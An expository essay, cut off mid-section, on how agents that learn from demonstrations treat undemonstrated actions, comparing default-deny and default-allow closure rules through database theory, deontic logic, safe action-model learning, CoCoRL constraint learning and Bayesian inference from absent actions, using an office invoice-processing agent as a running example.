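# Default-Deny and Default-Allow: How Agents Generalize Permissions from Demonstrations

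## What demonstrations leave open, and two ways to fill the gap

An agent can learn a task from demonstrations, without being given a full set of written rules. A demonstration here is a recorded example of someone doing the task using only permitted actions, and the agent infers from these recordings what it may do. The recordings show some permitted actions but no forbidden ones. They also leave out many permitted actions that nobody had occasion to take. Sooner or later the agent could take an action that appears in no demonstration, and it needs some way to decide how to treat such undemonstrated actions.

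Suppose an office agent has observed 30 sessions of invoice processing. In each session, a clerk opens an invoice, matches it to an order, files it and marks it as paid. The agent now does the work alone. In its first week, it could create a missing subfolder for one invoice, email a supplier about an amount that doesn't match the order, and delete the duplicate of an invoice that arrived twice. The office software makes all three actions available, but none of them occurs in the 30 sessions.

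A closure rule settles the status of every action that the evidence does not cover. Default-deny forbids whatever nobody has shown or stated to be permitted, so the agent creates no subfolder, sends no email and deletes nothing. Default-allow permits whatever nobody has shown or stated to be forbidden, so the agent does all three. Each rule treats the three actions alike because it depends only on whether the evidence covers an action, not on how useful or dangerous the action is. This looks a little odd, since people in most offices would worry about a deletion but not about a new subfolder.

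### Closing a list

Database theory ran into the same problem in the 1970s. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) distinguished two ways of treating a statement missing from a record. The closed-world assumption treats it as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown because the record supports only what follows from it. Reiter uses an airline's database as an example that suits the closed-world assumption. If it has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, one concludes that the flight does not.

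Reiter's other example shows why the assumption is useful. A small database has four teachers, three students and four entries recording who teaches whom. Two of the teachers appear in entries with student B, so the obvious answer to "Who does not teach B?" is the other two. On the open-world treatment the answer is nobody, because no entry rules those two out. To get the obvious answer, one would have to enter the negative facts as well, and there are eight of them against four positive ones. In a large database the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones, so it is much easier to record only the positive facts and treat any missing fact as false. Formally, one adds to the database the negation of every simple statement that one cannot prove from it. Reiter was explicit that the convention presumes total knowledge of the domain, so it does not work when nobody knows whether a certain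 teacher has a certain student.

*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) turns the same idea into a procedure, in which a query system may infer not-P if every possible proof of P fails. In the office example, the program searches the evidence for a proof that the agent may delete duplicates, finds none, and returns "not permitted". Clark also identified the tacit assumption behind such negative conclusions. They follow from a "completed" database, in which the stated grounds for a claim are the only grounds there are.

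Default-allow makes a closed-world assumption, just as default-deny does. It treats the list of forbidden actions as complete, while default-deny treats the list of permitted actions that way. Under an open-world assumption, whether the deletion is permitted would be unknown. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's online textbook of artificial intelligence, gives an example in which the user of a wiring diagnosis system reports which switches are up and which circuit breakers are broken. The system concludes that every other switch is down and every other breaker is fine. The default looks pessimistic for switches and optimistic for breakers only because of which list the user keeps for each.

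Permissions work the same way. The 30 sessions yield a list of four permitted actions and an empty list of forbidden ones. If the agent treats the list of permitted actions as complete, everything else is forbidden. If it instead treats the list of forbidden actions as complete, nothing is forbidden, so it may create, email and delete as it likes.

A notation that Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz introduced in 1991, and that Lierler (2024) reviews in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, makes this exact. It has two negations. "not p" means that p is not known to be true, while "¬p" means that p is false, so a query can return yes, no or unknown. The closed-world assumption then becomes a rule that a programmer adds for one chosen predicate and leaves out for the others. The two closure rules come out as follows, with the arrow read as "if":

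- Default-deny: ¬permitted(x) ← not permitted(x)
- Default-allow: ¬forbidden(x) ← not forbidden(x)

A designer cannot consistently close both lists if every action is either permitted or forbidden and the evidence leaves some action undecided. Suppose that action is emailing. The evidence entails "emailing is permitted or emailing is forbidden", but closing both lists adds "emailing is not permitted" and "emailing is not forbidden", which contradicts it. Reiter showed the same problem with a database containing only "a is P or b is P", which is consistent but becomes inconsistent under the closed-world assumption. Clark's completion avoids the contradiction but does not decide the case. If the designer writes both "permitted unless known to be forbidden" and "forbidden unless known to be permitted", the completion entails that exactly one of the two holds but not which, as an example of Poole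 and Mackworth's with the same structure shows. Somebody therefore has to choose which list to close, because logic does not determine it. Experiments are needed to find out which list people close when someone teaches them rules by example.

What would justify a choice is a reason to think that the chosen list is complete. A timetable is complete because an airline employs people to keep it so. The user who reports only the raised switches knows the convention and relies on it. The clerk had no such job. She was paying invoices, and the 30 sessions contain whatever those invoices happened to need. As a list of permitted actions, the record is almost certainly incomplete. As a list of forbidden actions it is in a worse state, because a demonstrator who keeps to permitted actions can never put an entry on it. It would be just as empty in an office with a thousand prohibitions as in an office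 with none. (The fact that the clerk never deleted anything may still be some evidence about deletion. How much depends on how often she would have done it had she been free to, and that is a question about probabilities which neither closure rule asks.)

### Believing the rule and acting on it

If neither list is known to be complete, an agent cannot safely believe either closure rule, but it can still act on one. For example, it can follow the policy "Do not delete a duplicate without asking" without taking a view on whether the office's rules forbid deleting duplicates. In the two-negation notation, the agent acts on "not permitted(x)" without deriving "¬permitted(x)".

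The belief and the policy usually produce the same behaviour, but they lead to different behaviour in several cases. Suppose the agent finds a subfolder that another clerk created yesterday. If it believes that creating subfolders is forbidden, it should conclude that the clerk broke a rule, and perhaps report her. If it merely refrains from creating subfolders, it has learned something useful about how this office works. Or suppose the supervisor asks why the duplicate is still in the folder. An agent with the belief answers that deletion is against the rules, which may be false, and the supervisor may repeat it to others. An agent with the policy answers that nobody has told it whether it may delete. It also has a reason to ask for permission, which the agent with the belief lacks because it considers the matter settled.

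The same distinction applies to default-allow, since an agent can go ahead until somebody objects without being confident that nobody has grounds to object.

The policy version of default-deny seems to deserve more confidence than the belief version, because it can be sound even if the 30 sessions leave out some permitted actions. However, it assumes that holding off on an action is acceptable while it's unclear whether the action is permitted.

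### Weak and strong permission

An act can be permitted in a weak or a strong sense, and default-allow provides only weak permission. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright drew this distinction in "The Analysis of Norms", a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963). An act is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it. It is strongly permitted if, roughly, the authority has considered its status and decided to permit it, though a strong permission may also follow from other norms the authority has issued.

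Von Wright had earlier held that permission is simply the absence of prohibition, but he gave up this view because nobody can list every conceivable act. New kinds of act keep appearing as skills and institutions change. (His example is that nobody could get drunk before people learned to distil alcohol. Beer is older than distillation, but the general point holds.) There will therefore always be many acts whose status an authority has never considered. Emailing suppliers about mismatched amounts may well be one of them. No office rule prohibits it, so it is weakly permitted, which is much weaker than having the manager's explicit approval.

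The difference has practical consequences in law. Governatori and Mullins (2019), in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, construct a small tax code for Italy. Anyone who lives there for more than 183 consecutive days in a year owes tax on worldwide income. A citizen of a treaty country who keeps fiscal residence at home is expressly exempt, which is a strong permission not to pay. Someone who stays for fewer than 183 days has only a weak permission not to pay, because the obligation doesn't apply to them. A further section requires people who are exempt on some ground other than the treaty to declare where they do pay, so only the weakly permitted group has to file a declaration, even though neither group owes the tax.

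A strong permission can also survive a new prohibition that would end a weak one. In *Permissive and Regulative Norms in Deontic Logic*, Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre interpret a strong permission as an explicit exception. On their account, an obligation is in force if it follows from the norms and no strong permission conflicts with it. Suppose the office manager announces that nobody may contact suppliers without approval. This ends a weak permission to email them, which was only the absence of such a rule. An explicit permission for the accounts team to query mismatched amounts would stand as an exception.

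The clerk filed invoices and kept to permitted actions, so filing is at least weakly permitted. We can't tell from the recording whether anyone ever decided to permit it, or who the permission applies to. Von Wright counts the subject, the person to whom a norm applies, among the components of every prescription. A permission for the clerk does not automatically extend to software doing her job, although we assume in the office example that it does.

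Von Wright's analysis identifies a problem with default-deny. He calls a system of norms closed if it has a rule permitting everything it does not forbid, and he asks whether a system could instead be closed by a rule forbidding everything it does not permit. Without restrictions, this second rule can make compliance impossible. If no norm permits deleting the duplicate and no norm permits leaving it where it is, the rule forbids both. Default-allow avoids this problem because an agent can be free to do something and also free not to do it.

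Von Wright repairs the rule by restricting it to doing, so that any act whose doing is not permitted is forbidden. Refraining from such an act is then permitted. A workable default-deny therefore assumes that leaving things alone is always all right. That assumption is probably harmless for the duplicate invoice, but less obviously so for an invoice that is due tonight and needs an email to the supplier first.

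### Two errors and what can expose them

A closure rule can err by treating a forbidden action as permitted (a false permission) or a permitted action as forbidden (a false prohibition). Suppose the office lets anyone create subfolders but forbids deleting any invoice, even a duplicate, because the auditors want every copy. Default-deny gets the deletion right but commits a false prohibition on subfolders, while default-allow gets subfolders right but commits a false permission on the deletion.

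The supplier email is harder to score. If nobody has ever considered it, sending it is permitted in the weak sense but not the strong one, so whether a refusal counts as an error depends on which sense is used. When the agent asks the manager, her answer may create the rule rather than report an existing one.

Let P be the set of actions that the office permits, and let S be the agent's safe set, the set of actions it treats as permitted. A false prohibition is an action in P but outside S, and a false permission is an action in S but outside P. Every demonstration draws its actions from P, so further demonstrations can include actions the agent wrongly prohibits but never actions it wrongly permits.

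Now suppose the clerk records a 31st session, in which she creates a subfolder. The default-deny agent had left that action out of S. The session shows that the action is in P, so the agent can correct its false prohibition by adding the action to S. The default-allow agent wrongly includes deletion in S. To correct this, it would need evidence that deletion is outside P. Permitted demonstrations only show that certain actions are inside P, so they can never expose a false permission, however many the clerk records.

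Default reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that adding a fact can remove a conclusion. In Poole and Mackworth's example, an agent assumes that a resort is away from the beach until somebody reports that it is on one. "Creating subfolders is not permitted" is the same kind of conclusion. It rests on the absence of an entry permitting the action, which a demonstration can supply. "Deleting duplicates is not forbidden" rests on the absence of an entry forbidding the action, which only a source other than a demonstration could supply.

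The asymmetry has limits. A demonstration can expose a false prohibition, but if the clerk never needs a permitted action, an agent that relies on demonstrations alone will keep treating it as prohibited. The argument also assumes that the clerk follows the rules in every demonstration. If the clerk once deleted a duplicate against the rules and the recording was included in the demonstrations, a default-deny agent acquires a false permission that no later session will remove. Other kinds of evidence can expose a false permission, such as a written rule, a correction from the supervisor, or an audit, though the audit would come only after the file was deleted.

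The asymmetry concerns which mistakes get noticed, not how much harm they do, so it also doesn't establish that default-deny is the better rule. An agent that stops to ask forty times a day makes mistakes that are very easy to notice, but they still waste a lot of the user's time.

### What counts as the same action

To apply either closure rule, the agent must first determine whether an action has already appeared in a demonstration. In von Wright's account, the content of a norm is a generic act, such as filing an invoice, which people carry out as individual acts on particular occasions. A recording contains only individual acts. It shows that at 10:42 on 4 March the clerk moved invoice 2041, from a supplier called Harlow, into the folder "Harlow/March", but not which generic act this was.

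If the agent takes the description exactly as it stands, moving invoice 2042 is an act the clerk never demonstrated. Strict default-deny on exact descriptions permits the agent only to replay the 30 recordings, which is useless because the clerk has already paid those invoices. A looser description, "move an invoice into its supplier's folder", lets the agent move invoice 2042. An even looser one, "change the contents of a folder", also fits what the clerk did, but it covers creating a subfolder and deleting a duplicate too. An agent that adopts it will do both while still following default-deny.

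Lawyers and logicians face the reverse problem, in which they have a general rule and must decide which particular cases it covers. Governatori and Mullins discuss a law against camping on public streets at any time. The philosopher Lou Goble remarked that a camper would have a poor defence if he pleaded that the law never mentioned Thursday night. John Broome replied that the camper has breached the law against camping at any time, and that no separate law about Thursdays is needed. Governatori and Mullins agree with Broome, but allow that legal systems probably derive specific prohibitions from general ones by default, unless a more specific norm, such as a permission to camp on Tuesdays, overrides the general one.

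General permissions do not extend to specific cases as readily. A clerk's permission to file invoices does not settle whether she may file one in the payroll folder. The agent also has to reason in the other direction, from single cases to a general rule, with no written law to set the limit. Engineers who follow least privilege, the principle that a program or user gets only the access its task needs, must likewise decide how general to be when they turn a log of past activity into access rules. Rules that cover only the files in the log would block tomorrow's invoice, while a rule that covers the whole disk would let the agent delete the archive.

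## Learners that allow only what the demonstrations guarantee

An agent that only repeats its demonstrations can't do any new work, so it has to treat some undemonstrated actions as permitted. Whether it can do this without risking allowing forbidden actions depends on what it already knows about the form of the rules.

Suppose an office lets clerks pay an invoice without a second signature if the amount falls within a certain range. The agent knows this rule but not where the range begins or ends. In the demonstrations, the clerk pays invoices for €120, €340 and €900 without a second signature. Any range that contains these amounts also contains every amount between €120 and €900, so the agent can safely pay a €500 invoice without a second signature, even though it has never seen one. It can't be sure about €950, because the range might stop at €900.

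### The smallest set that fits the examples

As before, P is the set of permitted actions and S is the agent's safe set. The agent starts with a class of candidates, which are all the sets that P might be. It discards every candidate that leaves out a demonstrated action, then permits only the actions that all the remaining candidates contain. If the demonstrations show only permitted actions, the agent never discards P, so S can't contain anything outside P. The agent may still refuse to pay €950 when the limit is €1,000, which is a false prohibition, but it makes no false permissions. A new demonstration can only eliminate candidates, so S may grow but never shrinks.

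*Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) credits this rule to Natarajan, who observed that it is the best choice for a learner that sees only positive examples (here, permitted actions). A learner that permitted anything more would permit an action that some remaining candidate leaves out, and that candidate could be P.

A class is closed under intersection if the overlap of its members is always a member too. For such a class, S is the smallest candidate that fits the examples. Ranges have this property, and the agent can find S by taking the lowest and highest amounts it has seen.

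Other classes lack this property. Suppose the office permits amounts up to one limit because they are small, and amounts above a second, higher limit because a director has already signed them. The forbidden gap might then lie between €120 and €340, or between €340 and €900. These possibilities give two different smallest candidates, and an agent that picks one of them may permit amounts the office forbids. It can instead permit only what all the candidates share, but they share only the three amounts it has already seen, so it is back to replaying the demonstrations.

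An agent that permits nothing avoids every false permission, so learning theorists also require a learner to permit most future cases drawn from the same source as its examples. In the definition that Mordoch and colleagues use, a class is learnable from positive examples if some learner can, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a set that contains no false permissions and covers at least a share 1 − ε of those future cases. The designer chooses the small numbers ε and δ. The definition allows only one-sided error, meaning a few false prohibitions but no false permissions.

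### Treating every constant fact as a condition

Whether an action is all right usually depends on the situation. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, apply the smallest-set idea to planning, in which a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A state gives a value to each variable on a fixed list. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the program can use it, and effects, which are the values it sets. Nobody tells the planner what these are. It has recordings of plans that succeeded, with every variable visible at every step, and it may not experiment. (One of their examples is a team of nano-robots delivering drugs inside a patient, which may get no second attempt.)

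For each recorded use of an action a, let s be the state before it and s′ the state after it. The planner then assumes the following:

- preconditions of a = ⋂ s, the values that held before every recorded use
- effects of a = ⋃ (s′ \ s), the values that some recorded use changed

The planner never uses an action that appears in no recording, and it also applies default-deny to recorded actions in unfamiliar situations.

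Stern and Juba illustrate this with one truck, one package and three locations, A, B and C. In the first recording, the truck drives from A to B, picks up the package, drives to C and unloads it. The only recorded drive from A to B began with the truck at A and the package at B, so the planner treats both facts as preconditions. It also allows the drive from B to C only with the package on board, and it won't pick up the package at A or C. In a second recording, the truck makes the same drives with the package elsewhere. The package's location is then no longer in the intersection, so the only precondition left for each drive is the truck's own location.

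A plan built this way can't fail. An action could go wrong because the current state doesn't allow it or because it has an unexpected result. The real preconditions held before every recorded use of the action, so they are all among the assumed ones. Any state that satisfies the assumed preconditions therefore allows the action. The planner can miss an effect when the action sets a variable to a value that the variable already had before every recorded use. In that case, the planner has also listed that value as a precondition, so it will use the action only where the value already holds and the missed effect changes nothing.

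Juba, Le and Stern (2021) proved in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* that, given the same recordings, no learner guaranteed to be safe could allow an action in more states than this planner does. Any fact that held before every recorded use of an action might be a real precondition, so a learner that ignored it could fail.

### How many demonstrations the planner needs

The planner is safe after any number of recordings, including none, when it can't do anything at all. More recordings only help it solve more problems. Stern and Juba show that the following number m is enough:

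m ≥ (2 ln d) · (|A|/ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))

Here |A| is the number of actions, |X| is the number of variables, and d is the largest number of values any variable can take. With 10 actions, 20 two-valued variables, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first two factors come to about 138.6 and the bracket to 20 + 8.64, so m is about 3,970. After that many recordings, there is at least a 95% chance that the planner can solve at least 90% of new problems of the recorded kind. Halving ε would double m, but dividing δ by 10 would add only about 460 recordings.

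The proof divides the 10% of problems that the planner may leave unsolved into two halves. The first half allows for rare actions. The planner may never learn an action that occurs in fewer than one recording in 200, but ten such actions together affect at most 5% of problems. The second half allows for problems in which the planner knows all the actions but still requires a precondition that isn't real. The first half is the worrying one for the office agent, because deleting a duplicate may come up only once in 300 sessions, and the agent could meet its target without ever learning to do it.

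The bound seems to contain a small counting error. The proof allows two possibilities for each two-valued variable in a precondition, but there are three, because an action can require the variable to be true, require it to be false, or not depend on it. Juba and colleagues count three in their later proof. With three, the same argument gives about 4,470 recordings for this example, still the same order of magnitude.

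Both figures are worst-case guarantees, and a learner may need far fewer recordings if it can combine data from similar actions. Juba and colleagues describe actions with parameters, so that driving from A to B and driving from B to C both count as "drive a truck from one place to another". One recorded drive then gives the learner information about all drives. For a small delivery problem with ε = δ = 0.05, their bound is 324 recordings, however many trucks and places there are. In twelve standard domains from a planning competition, their learner recovered the real action model from at most two recordings.

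This saving depends on having the right description of an action. In the payroll example, if the recordings include which supplier each folder belongs to, the agent will see that the clerk always chose the folder of the invoice's supplier, and it will keep that as a condition. If nothing in the recordings distinguishes payroll from a supplier's folder, the agent will treat payroll like any other folder. Every guarantee in this literature depends on the vocabulary someone chose for describing actions before learning started.

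### From plans that work to actions that are allowed

Stern and Juba call a plan safe if it runs to the end and reaches its goal. Such a plan can still include actions that aren't permitted. For example, the office software will successfully delete a duplicate invoice even if the auditors have forbidden it.

To apply the result to permissions, one can treat "the office permits this" as another precondition of an action. The argument then works as before, but only if every recorded action was permitted when the clerk took it. In planning, the corresponding assumption mostly holds automatically, because an impossible action fails and so doesn't appear in a recording of successful plans. But a forbidden deletion does succeed, and its recording looks just like the others.

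The rules must also stay the same after the recordings end and depend only on things the recordings show. If the manager approved a payment by phone, and the recording contains no variable for phone calls, the agent can't learn that approval was necessary. Mordoch and colleagues list extensions of this family of learners that handle partly visible states and actions with random results, but even these can't learn a fact that no recording captures.

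Finally, the rule must have the form "permitted whenever all of these facts hold". Suppose the office allows a large payment if either the manager or the auditor has signed. In one session only the manager has signed, and in another only the auditor. Neither signature was present in both sessions, so the intersection contains neither, and the agent concludes that it may pay with no signature. The learner was designed to avoid false permissions like this one, but it considered only rules of the "all of these" form. P was therefore never among the candidates, and the argument for the smallest set fails at its first step.

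When the assumptions do hold, the agent wrongly prohibits many actions. If the clerk never happened to work during an audit, the agent will refuse to file invoices during one. It will also refuse if any other recorded fact that was constant by accident changes, such as the version number of the accounting software.

### Mixing demonstrations

Some rules limit how often something may happen without forbidding it. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for learning such limits called CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning). CoCoRL evaluates a policy, which is a way of choosing an action in every state, by its average behavior.

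The designer picks d features that describe each step, such as whether a car is speeding. The feature expectations of a policy π, written f(π), are the expected totals of these features over a run, with later steps counting for less. Each constraint j requires a weighted sum of the feature expectations to stay within a limit, φⱼ · f(π) ≤ ξⱼ. The weights φⱼ, the limits ξⱼ and each demonstrator's goal are unknown, but every demonstrator is known to have kept to the same constraints.

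CoCoRL takes the feature expectations of the demonstrated policies π₁, …, πₖ and permits every policy whose own feature expectations are a weighted average of theirs:

S = {π : f(π) = Σ λᵢ f(πᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1}

This is the convex hull of the demonstrations. With two features and three demonstrations, it is a triangle with the demonstrations at its corners.

Suppose one clerk sends suppliers an average of four invoice emails a day and postpones no invoices, while another sends no emails and postpones an average of six invoices. A policy that averages two emails and three postponements a day is halfway between them. Since each constraint is a weighted sum, its value for this policy is also halfway between its values for the two clerks. Both clerks are within the limit, so the policy is too. The same reasoning applies to any weighted average of any number of demonstrations,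 so every policy in S satisfies the constraints.

A policy with two emails and one postponement is outside S, even though it seems more cautious, because the demonstrations don't rule out a constraint that requires a minimum number of postponements. A policy of doing nothing is also outside S, unless some mixture of the clerks' policies averages zero emails and zero postponements. Von Wright's workable version of default-deny assumes that doing nothing is always permitted, but CoCoRL does not.

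Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe. The hull has flat faces, and each face corresponds to a constraint of the permitted form. Imagine a world in which those faces are exactly the true constraints. All the demonstrators could have behaved just as they did in that world, and every policy outside the hull would be forbidden. The learner can't tell whether it is in that world, so it can't safely add anything. (If one assumes that the demonstrators did as well as the rules allowed, one can also show that some policies are certainly forbidden, but that requires reasoning about the rewards they passed up.)

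The guarantee covers only limits on averages of the chosen features. Suppose the office lets a clerk either email the supplier or postpone the payment, but never both for the same invoice. One clerk always emails and another always postpones. A policy that does both for half of the invoices and neither for the rest has the same averages as an even mixture of the two clerks, so CoCoRL permits it. The designer could prevent this by adding a feature that counts the invoices for which a clerk does both. Both clerks would score zero on that feature, so every policy in the hull would too.

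### When the safe set becomes large enough

Lindner and colleagues measure how much reward the agent loses by staying inside S. This loss, called regret, is the difference between the best reward available under the true constraints and the best available in S. They show that regret falls to zero if the demonstrations are optimal for a variety of goals, the rewards are weighted sums of the same features, and future goals come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' goals.

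Under these conditions, the best permitted policy for any goal is at a corner of the permitted region, which has finitely many corners. Apart from some degenerate cases, each corner that a future goal is likely to need will eventually appear in a demonstration, and the agent then loses nothing by being confined to the hull. This isn't guaranteed if the demonstrators are merely safe. If every clerk is far more cautious than the rules require, S stays small however many of them the agent watches.

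The number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of features. If N is an upper bound on the number of corners, the result requires log(δ/N) / log(1 − δ/N) demonstrations to make the chance of any regret at most δ. N is typically on the order of n^⌊d/2⌋ for n constraints and d features. If N equals n^⌊d/2⌋, then with ten constraints and δ = 0.05, four features give N = 100 and about 15,200 demonstrations, while eight features give N = 10,000 and about 2.4 million demonstrations.

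Lindner and colleagues extend the result to demonstrators who choose better policies more often than worse ones, but don't always choose the best. Their finite bound seems too strong for exact optimality, because the proof treats a probability density as the probability of hitting a corner exactly, which is zero if demonstrators choose from a continuous range of policies. The expected regret still seems to shrink towards zero as demonstrations are added, because their hull gradually fills the permitted region.

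The learner also has to estimate each clerk's average behaviour from many of that clerk's sessions, because a single session doesn't reveal it. Relying on estimates weakens the guarantee to "exceeds no limit by more than a small margin, with high probability". The learner can enforce the exact limits by allowing for the uncertainty in every estimate, but the resulting safe set may be empty when there are few sessions per clerk.

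### Gridworlds and an intersection

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on simulated 10 × 10 grids. The agent earned rewards at 20 goal cells, and four constraints limited how often it could visit 10 other cells. The researchers ran each method 7,800 times, across 100 random seeds, 26 numbers of demonstrations and three tests. The first test used the same kind of goals as the demonstrations, and the second used new goals. In the third, the agent always moved as intended, whereas in the demonstrations it had made a random move with probability 0.2. CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies, and their reward approached the best permitted as the number of demonstrations increased.

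An idealised imitator that reused whichever demonstrated policy scored best did as well as CoCoRL in the first two tests. It broke the constraints in the third because the random moves had stopped, so the same choices led to different cells. CoCoRL had learned limits on visits to cells, which still applied.

Three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that a demonstrator was pursuing, all produced unsafe policies. One of them even had access to the demonstrators' true rewards. To see how this can happen, suppose an office has two reviewers and neither may receive more than half of the invoices, so the clerk picks a reviewer by tossing a coin. Rewards alone can explain the coin toss only if she values both reviewers equally. Sending every invoice to the first reviewer would then be just as good by those rewards, but it breaks the rule.

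The second experiment used a driving simulator with a four-way intersection. The demonstrators had different goals and driving styles but shared four constraints. They could exceed the speed limit in at most 20% of steps, drive too close to another car in at most 20%, leave the road in at most 10% and be in a collision in at most 5%. A policy within those limits counts as "safe" here, even if it sometimes collides. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL achieved high rewards and stayed within the limits, and it still did when the other drivers became more aggressive. The methods that inferred rewards usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances. Each setting was tested with only five random seeds.

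When the optimiser couldn't find a policy in S, the program fell back on a controller that stopped before the intersection and earned no reward. This relied on the researchers' knowledge that stopping was safe in this simulator. In another setting, somebody would have to check whether stopping was safe.

In one test, all the demonstrators turned left or right, and the agent then had to drive straight on. CoCoRL managed this, even though it permits only mixtures of what it has seen, because the researchers gave its constraint learner only the four simulator features that recorded unsafe events. The simulator had five other features, including one that recorded whether the car had reached the goal straight ahead. With all nine, every demonstration would have scored zero on that feature, so every mixture would have too, and driving straight on would have been outside S. Lindner and colleagues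 say that the method also works with all nine features but needs more, and more varied, demonstrations to learn that the other five are harmless.

In effect, the researchers applied default-deny to four kinds of danger and default-allow to everything else, including the direction of travel. That was reasonable at an intersection where people knew the dangers in advance. But it means the experiment can't show how well the method would do if the list left out an important danger.

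### Conditions that no safe learner can acquire

Mordoch and colleagues extend the conservative planner to numeric variables, assuming that an action's numeric conditions are linear inequalities that must all hold. The states that satisfy such conditions form a convex region, so the learner again takes the convex hull, this time of the states in which it observed the action.

Mordoch and colleagues give the example of a farming problem with an action that moves a worker from one farm to a neighbouring one. The action's real numeric condition is that the first farm has at least one worker. The learner tracks the number of workers on the first farm, the number on the second, and a running cost. It has seen the action three times, with the values (2, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (11, 0, 0). Their first algorithm, N-SAM, can't use the action yet, because with three variables it needs at least four observations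 that don't all lie in one plane. An improved version, N-SAM*, works within the plane containing the three observations and permits the action for any values in the triangle they form. The second farm was empty in every observation, so N-SAM* will not move a worker to a farm that already has one. Mordoch and colleagues prove that no safe learner could permit more on this evidence.

For some conditions, more examples don't solve the problem. A condition that compares two variables, such as x ≤ y, is not learnable in the sense defined earlier, with no false permissions and few false prohibitions. Ordinary rules can take this form, such as one that lets an office's clerks pay an invoice only if the amount doesn't exceed the remaining budget.

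Suppose we plot each recorded payment as a point, with the amount on one axis and the budget on the other, and all the points lie on a circle. A new point on the circle is always outside the hull of the earlier ones, so a straight line can separate it from them. The true rule might therefore forbid the new payment, and a safe learner has to refuse it. Even after a thousand payments, the learner will refuse nearly every new one. Real payments are unlikely to fall on a circle, and with more ordinary data the hull would gradually cover more of the permitted payments. But the definition requires a guarantee for every possible source of examples, and the circle shows that there isn't one. The learner is still safe and may be useful, but nobody can guarantee in advance how useful it will be.

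Mordoch and colleagues report the same negative result for conditions that join two inequalities with "or", such as the rule that permits small and large payments but not medium ones. The strongest class they know to be learnable is axis-aligned boxes, in which each variable has its own range and no condition compares one variable with another. For example, an agent can learn that payments must be between €50 and €1,000 and invoices at most 60 days old.

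A designer can sometimes turn a difficult condition into an easy one. If the recordings include the budget left after each payment as a variable, the budget rule becomes "the remainder is at least zero", a range on a single variable. The agent can learn this from positive examples, though at first it will allow only payments that leave at least the smallest remainder it has seen. But the designer has to suspect before recording starts that the remainder matters.

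## When an absent action is evidence of a prohibition

The learners described so far refuse an undemonstrated action whether the clerk never had a use for it or passed up a hundred chances to take it. They are designed never to permit a prohibited action, so they don't consider how likely a prohibition is. They therefore ignore useful evidence. If duplicates kept arriving and the clerk never deleted one, a colleague would begin to suspect a rule against deleting them.

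### Thirty sessions without the action

How strong that suspicion should be depends mainly on two numbers. Let p be the probability, before anyone has watched a session, that the action is permitted. Let q be its use probability, the chance that the clerk would have taken the action in a given session had it been permitted. If the action is permitted and the sessions are independent, she goes n sessions without taking it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If it is forbidden, she is certain to go without it, because a demonstrator keeps to permitted actions. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is permitted after n sessions without it is:

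p(1 − q)ⁿ / [p(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − p]

The office agent has watched 30 sessions. Suppose nine offices in ten let clerks create subfolders. Every supplier in the recordings already had the folders it needed, so q is zero. The agent has no idea whether the clerk may email a supplier or delete a duplicate, so it starts at p = 0.5 for each. If these actions were permitted, the clerk would email a supplier in about one session in 100 and delete a duplicate in about one in ten.

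| Action | p | q | (1 − q)³⁰ | Probability permitted after 30 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a subfolder | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Email a supplier | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Delete a duplicate | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

All three actions are equally absent from the recordings, but only the deletion now looks forbidden. Each session without an action multiplies the odds that it is permitted by 1 − q. For the deletion, the odds halve about every seven sessions. For the email they halve about every 69, so the agent would need some 315 sessions to become as suspicious of emailing as it already is of deleting. An agent that believed default-deny would put all three probabilities at 0, and one that believed default-allow would put them all at 1. (What to do about an action that is 43% likely to be permitted is a separate question, which depends on what each error would cost.)

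An absent action is evidence of a prohibition only if the demonstrator had both an occasion and a reason to act. The use probability combines the chance that an occasion arises with the chance that the clerk would then act. A q of 0.1 for the deletion could mean that a duplicate arrives in one session in eight and that she would delete four out of five. If the recordings show her inbox as well as her clicks, the agent can count the occasions instead of estimating them. If no duplicate arrived in the 30 sessions, the probability that deletion is permitted stays at 0.5. If four arrived and she deleted none, it falls to about 0.002, because she would have had only a one-in-five chance of keeping each duplicate if deletion were permitted.

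The result is sensitive to q. If q were 0.05, the probability after 30 sessions would be 0.18, and if it were 0.2, the probability would be 0.001. The recordings don't contain q, because it describes what the clerk would have done under a different rule. The agent has to estimate q from another source, such as an office that allows deletions or a model of what the clerk is trying to achieve.

Psychologists have studied the same inference. In *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, Hsu and colleagues describe two explanations for why an event hasn't occurred. It may be possible but not have happened yet, or it may never happen. On their analysis, the less likely the absence would be if the event were possible, the more it should move a learner towards the second explanation.

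### How the examples were chosen

An absent action may not be evidence of a prohibition, depending on how the examples were chosen. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, distinguish two assumptions a learner can make. Under weak sampling, the examples are generated independently of the set being learned, and each is then labeled as belonging to it or not. Under strong sampling, the examples are drawn from the set itself.

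Suppose an office lets clerks pay invoices up to a limit without a second signature, and the limit is either €1,000 or €10,000 with equal probability. An agent learns that payments of €120, €340 and €900 were allowed. If a software vendor made up those three amounts and the manager approved each one, this is weak sampling. She would have approved all three under either limit, so the odds stay even.

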